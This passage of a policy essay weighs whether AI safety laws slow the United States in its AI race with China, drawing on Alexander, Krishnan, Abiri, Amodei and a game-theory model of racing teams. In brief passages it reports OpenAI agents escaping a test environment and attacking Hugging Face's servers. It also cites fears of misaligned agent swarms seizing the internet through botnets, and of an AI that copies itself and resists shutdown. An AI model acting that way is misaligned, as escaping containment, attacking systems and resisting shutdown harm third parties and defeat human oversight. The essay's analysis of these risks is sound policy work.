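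Alexander thinks laws like Colorado's matter more in a contest with China because China is competing mainly in applications. In his account, China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. It spends about ten years catching up in chips and meanwhile accepts models that are one or two years behind, using smuggled hardware and stolen techniques to stop the gap from growing. It then puts those models into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. If that's right, a law like Colorado's hinders America more than a safety law does, because it affects applications, where America is weakest, while a safety law slightly slows model development, where America is strongest. Alexander would ask almost nothing of ordinary users for the sake of safety, but he thinks places such as biohazard laboratories and missile silos should protect themselves against AI attacks.

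Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect, so nobody can check fears about its effects against experience. Elon Musk's xAI sued, the Justice Department joined on its side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. On May 14, a few weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

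The new law is much lighter. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that it drops the impact assessments, the risk management program and the general duty of care. Institutions must instead notify people before using AI in decisions such as those on jobs or loans, and explain the AI's role if the decision goes against them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

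Part of Alexander's concern still applies, because the replacement covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But an institution can meet the first duty with a prominent public notice, which shouldn't deter many clinics from using AI. The cost remains unknown. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of its rules' cost to businesses.

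Even a burdensome law of this kind would do little for Chinese developers inside Colorado. The duties apply to the use of AI, so a hospital in Denver owes its patients the same notice whether it runs an American or a Chinese model. The law would harm the US by slowing American adoption, which helps China only if deployment decides the contest.

### Could a safety law widen the lead?

Alexander gives four reasons why safety laws might help the United States against China. The first is security. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and measures that stop an AI from escaping a data center also help keep Chinese spies out. Krishnan replies that the weights are worth billions of dollars and companies already guard them accordingly. He adds that better security slows China only if Chinese progress depends on theft, and he doesn't think it currently does.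 SB 53 also requires only a description, so it improves security only where that description would embarrass the company.

It is clearer how chip tracking would help. Safety advocates want governments to know where advanced chips are, partly so they could monitor an international pause, and the same technology would expose smuggling. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as Alexander describes them, don't require chip tracking. An estimate that includes this benefit also has to include the cost of the location checks, which is the part of the second 1% that his reader found hardest to believe.

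Alexander also argues that Chinese officials and scientists are having their own debate about whether safety would hold them back too much, and that American caution would help the cautious side. This is possible, but he offers little evidence that American state laws influence anyone in Beijing. A reader of Astral Codex Ten warned that the Chinese government might promote sincere safety advocates to win concessions. The reader proposed checking whether these advocates asked the United States to limit itself first, in return for a promise that China would follow.

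Alexander's last reason is that a small rule now could prevent a much harsher one later. Governments overreact after disasters, and he thinks that even a minor AI accident could do to the industry what the attacks of September 11, 2001 did to aviation. If a law halved the chance of such an accident and added 1% to training costs, it would probably be worth it. A partial test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Washington's main response by the end of September was a voluntary accord. So Alexander seems to have overestimated how easily an accident causes panic, although one that killed people might still produce the reaction he fears.

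Together, these reasons make it plausible that a cheap law helps the American lead on net. However, Alexander does not quantify any of them, and a law like SB 53 directly provides only the security benefit.

### Krishnan on friction

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan first objects to measuring the burden as a share of the budget. That measure works only if a company can keep its safety staff separate from everyone else, which he says no organization can do. By his count, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He believes they slow the company by far more than 2.5% because other people have to wait for them and plan around them, though he grants that they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

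Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his estimate already included friction. He said the direct cost was 0.1% and the insiders had multiplied it by ten to cover complexity, personnel and delay, so adding friction again would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he saw friction as a limit on how fast an organization can move, which needn't be proportional to spending.

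Suppose a research team needs ten days to run an experiment, study the result and start the next one, and a new rule adds a one-day review to each round. The reviewers might be only 1% of the payroll, but the team would slow by about 9%, from 18 rounds in six months to just over 16. If the same review happened only once, before the finished model went on sale, the team would lose a single day.

Krishnan is right that we can't tell from a budget share which of these will happen, but the text of the law gives some indication. The duties in SB 53 concern published policies, serious incidents and the risks of finished or nearly finished models, and none requires a review of every experiment. A nervous legal department might add such reviews anyway. This version of Krishnan's argument would worry a developer most, but neither writer has evidence of how often legal departments do this.

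His own example doesn't provide that evidence. Krishnan later explained that he had pieced together the figure of 2,000 from older numbers and that it probably includes people who aren't lawyers. More importantly, he has no measurement of how much the lawyers slow Facebook down, and they presumably spend much of their time on work such as contracts and lawsuits, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

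He also wondered whether the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work. A reader who knows many AI researchers doubted this was a problem. The reader said that compliance with the EU's AI Act consists mostly of evaluating models, which is close to applied research, and that people are generally happy to do it.

### Ratchets and Chinese intentions

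Krishnan expects today's rules to grow, even if they are light now. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after 2001 and the Food and Drug Administration as cases where sensible rules created an apparatus that then expanded. Alexander uses aviation to make the opposite recommendation. He argues that disasters make the rules grow, so a light law that prevents one is worth having.

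AI law has moved in both directions so far. Colorado replaced its Act with a weaker one, California followed the vetoed SB 1047 with the milder SB 53, and the European Union postponed some of the duties it imposes. But legislators weakened or delayed these rules before they took effect. Krishnan's examples are rules backed by an agency and a compliance industry, and AI safety laws are too new to have either on that scale.

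Krishnan also doubts that China cares mainly about applications. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the Chinese government has often moved huge amounts of capital once it saw a strategic opportunity. Alexander replied that Beijing isn't behaving as if it expected superintelligence soon. It gives AI computing less support than it could, and it is rumored to force companies to use inferior Chinese chips so that China can become self-sufficient later. Krishnan thought the chip policy showed the reverse, a willingness to accept losses now for a long-term gain.

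Both readings fit the chip policy, and even if Beijing changed its mind, it would not have the chips right away. So Alexander's view is fairly safe for the next few years, and he doesn't extend it much further. He expects China to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035 and then probably overtake the United States. He also accepts that fear of China could become a relevant objection to safety laws strong enough to slow American AI.

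### The decision tree

Krishnan argues more broadly that Alexander is right only in some possible futures. He lists five things that could vary: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, how many companies have the best models, how much rules slow developers, and how soon China could catch up. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 combinations. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to assign probabilities and simulate them, but Alexander fairly objected that such an informal simulation can't support an opinion. Krishnan's decision tree is more useful because it shows what each conclusion depends on, starting with whether recursive self-improvement happens.

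| Does AI improve itself? | What else is true | Effect of a safety mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the first to superintelligence wins | The race is close and the mandate slows developers | Disaster |
| Yes | The race is close but the overhead is small | Doesn't matter |
| Yes | The American lead is durable and model quality decides | Even six months of delay might be fine |
| Yes | The American lead is durable and deployment decides | May not matter |
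| No, progress is gradual | Models decide and the compute advantage lasts | Nearly free |
| No | Models decide and China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | Applications decide and the rules slow deployment | A serious burden |
| No | Applications decide but the rules touch only models | Fine |

The mandate does harm in three of the eight rows, though that count doesn't show how likely each row is. The serious burden on applications comes from laws like Colorado's, which Alexander had already set apart. Krishnan himself describes the drag in a race between models as small. In the remaining row, the first, the race is close and the mandate really slows developers, so the result depends on the amount of friction, which neither writer can measure.

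A reader of Strange Loop Canon also questioned the first row, arguing that a country whose AI starts improving itself a few months before a rival's may be far ahead in capability but is still only a few months ahead in time. The rival can overtake it if the rival's AI then improves faster. To keep its lead, the first country would have to stop others from following, perhaps by buying up the world's chips.

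Alexander also asked what the -1.5% difference in Claude's simulation was supposed to mean. He wondered whether a future in which rules slow the United States by 1% or 2% counted against regulation as much as a future in which unregulated AI kills everyone counted in its favor. He agrees that regulation is probably neutral or harmful in most futures, but he thinks the few in which it prevents a catastrophe should outweigh the rest. Krishnan replied that this holds only if the laws now on offer would reduce the danger. He doubts they would, but this disagreement has little to do with China.

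In practice, Krishnan and Alexander are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Krishnan thinks rules can help with transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release, which covers most of Alexander's list. He also says that most current proposals don't yet seem to do the kind of damage he fears.

### Laws that the 1% doesn't describe

About 1% is a reasonable guess at the direct cost of a law like SB 53 to a company like OpenAI, and opponents of such laws have not shown that friction makes the true cost much larger. This estimate doesn't measure the burden of a law that makes developers wait for approval, because the wait delays the release equally whether the tests cost $25 million or nothing.

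The calculation applies even less to limits on computing power. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that safety advocates often ask governments to cap training runs at the size of the last generation. If a company has enough chips for a run five times the size of its last one, such a cap would keep it from using 80% of that capacity, and the share would rise with every data center it built. A third reader replied that advocates usually want rules this strict only under an international agreement.

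Alexander said the same about a pause, and noted that even a mutual pause might favor China. The United States is building AI while China is still building up its chip industry, so a treaty that stopped only AI development would let China continue the work it most needs to finish.

He expected the next requests after SB 53 to be modest. Within a year, members of Congress had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models. Neither bill has passed, but his estimate of "another 1%" doesn't cover them.

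## The argument that deregulating to win defeats itself

Alexander and Krishnan disagreed about how much a safety law slows AI developers. Other critics of the China argument ask how much the extra speed matters. If a lead over China disappears within months, or if rushing to get it makes everyone less safe, a country that drops its rules to win gains little, even if the rules were slowing it down.

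Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes this case at length. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the view that in a race for the most capable AI, every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove, so governments should put off rules until their lead is secure. He doesn't dispute that the United States and China are competing. He asks whether the sacrifice would deliver the security it promises, and says that it could do so only if three assumptions hold:

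1. A burst of deregulated speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter. (Abiri confusingly calls this the "low drag" assumption.)
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Few opponents of mandates hold a view as extreme as the one Abiri describes. A senator could accept SB 53's disclosure duties and still vote against a bill that delayed every release by three months. Abiri's evidence is relevant to that senator only if it helps show how much a three-month delay matters.

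### How long a lead lasts

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The margin shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private AI investment. Abiri mainly argues that copying gets cheap quickly. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them, and developers published about two-thirds of the foundation models they released in 2023.

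These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and American models were clearly ahead again in November 2026. But Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give a good explanation of why gaps tend to close. They argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI was more secretive about o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it released in September 2024. But the release showed everyone that giving a model more time to work through a problem improved its results. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

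Some technologies spread much more slowly than AI. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, where leads have lasted for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while advances in AI spread through papers, hired researchers and access to the models themselves. The distinction is fair, but frontier models also need large numbers of advanced chips, so part of the American lead in models depends on a technology that spreads slowly.

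Fast leaks also don't prove that a lead will be brief. Suppose every American advance reaches China after six months. As long as American developers keep making advances, they stay six months ahead, even though no single advantage lasts longer than that. Abiri and Arbel and Tokson show that individual advances spread quickly, which is compatible with a small lead that lasts for years.

The speed of diffusion can support either side of the debate about mandates. It makes sprinting less valuable because the leader can't keep its gains for long, but it also means that a leader that slows down can soon be passed. A country with a ten-year lead could spend a year on safety testing with little effect on its position, while one with a six-month lead might fall behind before the year was over. Abiri writes that "the field has already equalized" by the time a winner could use its lead, which an opponent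 of mandates could cite as a reason to hurry.

Catching up is easier than leading, a point Abiri cites in a footnote, and this would give the United States some protection if its developers paused. Once Chinese developers caught up, they would have no new American advances to copy and would have to do the harder work themselves. A long American pause would therefore be more likely to produce a tie than a large Chinese lead. How likely a tie is depends on how much of Chinese progress is imitation.

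Weak economic moats support the case for mandates more clearly. A moat is anything that stops customers from leaving, such as a network effect, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI models have few moats because users switch between models according to price and convenience. If so, an American developer that releases a model two months late can win its customers back. Arbel and Tokson admit that the question is open, and Microsoft is one reason for doubt. It can build AI into office software with more than 400 million paid seats, and those customers won't switch as easily as a programmer choosing between two models.

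### No finish line, unless AI improves itself

Like Nvidia's Huang, Arbel and Tokson think the contest has no finish line. A country could "win" a military AI race permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson say politicians should tell the public if that is what they mean by winning.

The best reply to this argument is that a country whose AI began to improve itself slightly earlier might pull far ahead within weeks. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as having enough technology for "complete world domination". The essay's author doubts that any country will pull ahead this way, given how China's technology is developing.

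Arbel and Tokson doubt it too. They say a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, but returns on technology usually diminish. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress eventually, and China may be better positioned than the United States to supply some of these. Rivals would then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows where this reply is weak. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead.

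| | Capability doubles every year | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| American advantage with a six-month lead | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| After a mandate costs one month | 1.3 times | 32 times |

In both columns China reaches today's American level in six months, so the American lead is six months in each. But in the second column the United States has overwhelmingly better AI during those months, and it could use that time to sabotage Chinese laboratories or dictate terms. Arbel and Tokson are right that the advantage would not last by itself, but an opponent of mandates can answer that it might last long enough to be used. The example also shows that a month's delay for testing matters little while progress is slow but could matter a great deal during rapid self-improvement.

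Abiri's reply to this objection is less convincing. He says that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. Even if that is true, those cases are weak evidence about AI, which, unlike a nerve agent, might design better versions of itself.

A stronger reply is that seeking overwhelming power is dangerous even if it works. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also think war might not happen, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The risk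 would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Some scholars expect faster development to calm relations between the powers, a possibility Sarah Kreps argues for in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

Better AI also wouldn't necessarily allow a country to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. But an advantage can matter without being decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and used the bomb against Japan, but it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Similarly, a few months of superior cyberweapons could affect a crisis over Taiwan without giving anyone control of the world.

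Another essay from the Lowy Institute takes the opposite view of how long the advantage would last, arguing that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, gains a nearly permanent monopoly. The author concludes that both governments might launch a system they knew to be unsafe, because they would fear the other side's success even more. If this is right, the size of the prize strengthens the temptation to skip safety work. Someone who believes it has a reason to oppose delay, but also a reason to want tests, since a country that lost control of its own AI would gain nothing by being first.

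### Can rules pay for themselves?

Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation is a serious burden. He argues that good rules often speed companies up, though his examples come mostly from other industries.

Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorization by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The time saving shows that a light procedure is faster than a heavy one, but not that it is faster than having none. The investment figure is also weak evidence, because companies that completed the tests were probably better prospects already.

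Abiri also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law let it collect fees from drug companies and later reforms followed. This is good evidence that a regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines works faster. But an opponent of approval before release could use the same figure, because a 9.9-month wait would be longer than even the highest recent estimate of the American lead, which is nine months.

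His example from the AI industry is IBM, which reported that standards for recording where data comes from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%. But IBM measured its own program, and a company that benefits from such standards can adopt them without a law.

Abiri is more persuasive about Europe. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes most of the technology gap between Europe and the United States to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. She accepts that digital regulation has costs, especially for small companies, but thinks it explains much less of the gap. This weakens Cruz's use of Europe's economy as a warning.

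He also concedes that bad rules can do great harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to a study he cites, and small banks suffered most. Given this, his claim that the choice between safety and innovation is "false" goes too far. His evidence supports the weaker claim that how much a rule harms innovation depends on how it is written.

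The theory behind his optimism is the Porter hypothesis, which the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995. They argued that a well-designed environmental rule can push companies to find innovations that offset some, all or even more than all of the cost of complying. A factory forced to cut its emissions, for example, might discover that it was wasting fuel. The hypothesis has a weak version, in which rules lead to more innovation of some kind, and a strong one, in which the company ends up better off than it would have been without the rule. Only the strong version would mean that mandates help American developers against Chinese ones.

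The evidence for the strong version is poor. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed studies of trade, employment, productivity, innovation and the location of factories. They found that rules can do measurable harm in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the harm is small next to general trends in production. They also found that rules lead to innovation in clean technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated companies. Abiri cites this review for the small effects and the innovation but leaves out that last finding.

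For AI, the review gives some support to Alexander's view that a sensible mandate costs little, but almost no support to the hope that a mandate pays for itself. The harm it describes comes in the short run, which is the period that matters when a lead lasts months. An innovation that repaid its cost after five years would come too late.

The strong version could still hold for some AI rules. A duty to test whether a model follows instructions might lead a developer to build a more reliable model, which customers would pay for. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research on making AI do what people want, and it helped make chatbots useful. But companies adopted it without any mandate. A test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has less obvious commercial value, because few customers want that ability or would notice its absence.

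Electric cars, Abiri's favorite example, are an odd choice for this debate. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which created demand for Tesla's product, but a duty to test AI models creates no comparable demand for the models. Abiri also writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which may not reassure someone who fears Chinese competition, since BYD is Chinese.

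### Security now and later

Abiri tests his third assumption over three periods, borrowing the framework from testimony that Amodei gave to the Senate in 2023.

Over the next year or so, he is most concerned about disinformation. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed stock prices down. He wants AI-made media to carry labels showing their origin, platforms to disclose how they promote content, and courts to hold platforms liable for harm they could have foreseen. These measures could improve security, but they hardly test the Regulation Sacrifice, because a duty on a social network doesn't slow the training of a frontier model. Labels and detectors also work best when the developer cooperates. OpenAI reported that its detector was more than 95% accurate on edited images from its own generator, but that is weak evidence of how well it would detect images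 from a Chinese open-weight model.

In the medium term, one to three years, Abiri is mainly concerned with biological weapons. Language models can explain laboratory procedures and help solve problems at each step, so people without much training can attempt more. Abiri recommends testing models before release and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The screening works whichever model an attacker used. If only Western governments require testing, it protects the public only until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. By Abiri's own account of diffusion, that could take a few months. The delay may still be worth having because it gives laboratories and health agencies time to prepare. Abiri recognizes that this protection is temporary and calls for international coordination, which a domestic law can't provide.

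Beyond three years, Abiri worries about AGI that nobody can control. A government can recall a faulty car but might not be able to recall an AI that had copied itself and resisted shutdown. The argument for tests before release is strongest here, because a mistake could be permanent. He rejects the view that democracies should build AGI first to give it their own values, arguing that others would soon steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards. His evidence is careless in places. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is from March 2023 and concerns the original Llama. Theft of weights is still a serious danger, though a government could respond by requiring better security rather than slowing development.

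He also answers the argument that rules could deny safety researchers the access they need to the newest models. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to continue research on recombinant DNA under strict guidelines, after a voluntary pause. The research flourished, and one of the organizers later wrote that it had caused no known public health incident in 33 years. Asilomar shows that caution need not stop science, but it is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the participants were not trying to beat a hostile power to a weapon.

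Arbel and Tokson add that racing itself makes AI less safe, because it rewards companies for releasing models early and gives those that neglect safety a patriotic excuse. It also tempts armies to let machines make decisions that people would make too slowly. In the war in Ukraine, both sides already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. A requirement to test commercial models wouldn't stop armies from using such weapons, but a law that applied to every American frontier company would remove some of the pressure on those companies to race each other.

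Arbel and Tokson still write that "an American lead in AI is worth having" and want the government to protect it through chip design, data centers and power generation. They object to treating the lead as a reason to skip the weighing of costs and benefits that governments do for medicines and cars. Their position is more defensible than Abiri's because they count losing a month of the lead as a real drawback.

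### A story that could make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, questions whether China is in this race at all. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this claim "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy of long-term development.

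If he is right, the race is mainly among American companies, and a law that binds all of them would slow most of the competitors at once. The foreign firm in the earlier three-firm example could still take customers, but it wouldn't be close to reaching superintelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look like threats to the other. American officials announce a race and spend more on AI, Chinese officials see a threat and do the same, and their spending then seems to prove the Americans right.

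Some evidence suggests that China needs little encouragement. Abiri himself writes that Communist Party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, and he quotes Xi Jinping ordering the country in 2018 to seize the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is consistent with this if it is only about superintelligence, since a government can want its own chips and strong AI companies without trying to build a machine that outthinks everyone. But that distinction doesn't show that China would hold back if superintelligence seemed close.

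A game-theory model from the research organization RAND also suggests that governments' incentives will continue to favor acceleration. The model weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, including war and loss of control. Because these are perceptions, talk of a race can change the result by making the prize look larger or the rival look closer.

Technology companies have an interest in spreading the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that the industry has used the story to seek looser regulation and military partnerships, although some of the people promoting it sincerely believe it. The article quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who says of Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But invoking China doesn't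 always work, as the failure of the moratorium on state AI laws shows.

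## The argument for slowing only as far as the lead allows

Some supporters of strict mandates agree that the race is real, that slowing down loses ground and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But they think a country nine months ahead can give up several months for safety work and still be ahead. If its rival agrees to slow down too, it may not have to give up any of its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. He said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

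The size of the lead limits how much time a country can gain by slowing down. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and work at three-quarters speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese catch up after three years, when the Americans have done 27 months' work in 36 months, a delay of nine months. At half speed, the Chinese catch up after 18 months, and the delay is again nine months. Slowing less spreads the delay over a longer period, but the total can't exceed the lead unless Chinese developers slow down too.

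### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out the best-known plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote it in September for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

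He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot by studying them. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI do what people intend.

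His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
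2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

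The first step does not slow anyone down, but the other two depend on it. A company that promises to wait two months before using a new model has little reason to keep its word if it thinks its rivals are cheating. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

Amodei's phrase echoes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that employees of AI companies published in July. The writer Jasmine Sun, on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, described the letter as one of the events that started the summer's escalating debate about AI safety.

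Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger action against smuggling and against Chinese developers' use of data centers abroad. He also wants protection against the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models. His reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, is that a large lead gives democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

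This part of the plan is essential because the present lead is too short to provide the extra year or two he wants. In November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rest of that time has to come from a wider lead or from China's agreement.

Widening the lead also takes time. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to do it over the next three to five years, so that both sides have more room to negotiate limits later. But he expects dangerous swarms within six to 12 months. If he is right about both, most of the breathing room will come later than he thinks the world first needs it.

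### How much safety a lead can pay for

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how a lead affects safety before these companies existed. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

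A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. (If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.) To see why, take a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, and suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the second team races. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.6, the second team has to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3. Racing no longer pays. With twice the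 lead, the leader could be completely safe. With twice the enmity, it could afford a safety level of only 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but adding one shows why a law that binds only American companies can still help. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.95, a Chinese company has 0.6, and enmity is 1. Without a law, the leading company can't raise its safety level above 0.05 without losing its lead to its American rival. A law that holds both American companies to the same level removes that threat, leaving only the Chinese company, which is 0.4 behind the leader. The law can therefore require a safety level of 0.4, eight times as high. If it requires 0.5, however, the Chinese company can win by taking almost no precautions.

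The American industry resembles this example. Amodei says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is less than their lead over China. If a mandate slows all of them, they can use their lead over China for safety, whereas a company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its American rivals.

Adding teams can also lower safety. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team bears the added risk of disaster from its own AI only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety when there are more teams.

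The formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every row, and more teams generally raise it. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. The safest row is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This complicates a policy of slowing only as far as the lead allows, because a country has to know the size of its lead to follow that policy.

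The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety always reduces speed and that the race ends with one winner, which Arbel and Tokson dispute. It also treats each team's capability as fixed and independent of other teams', but Chinese developers learn from American models.

### Would the follower slow down too?

In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated the effect of this dependence. The article calls it drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, as well as cheaper copies of training data and techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

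In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the government restricts what developers can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. The article estimates that the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, partly because a lead shrinks more slowly than the compute that supports it.

In the other, developers hold finished models longer before releasing them. Suppose that drafting is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, and that American companies delay their releases by six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may hardly change and could even widen. The earlier example, in which a 60-day federal test cut a six-month public lead to four months, assumed that Chinese developers would keep their pace. If they depend heavily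 on released models, the test would shorten the lead by less than two months.

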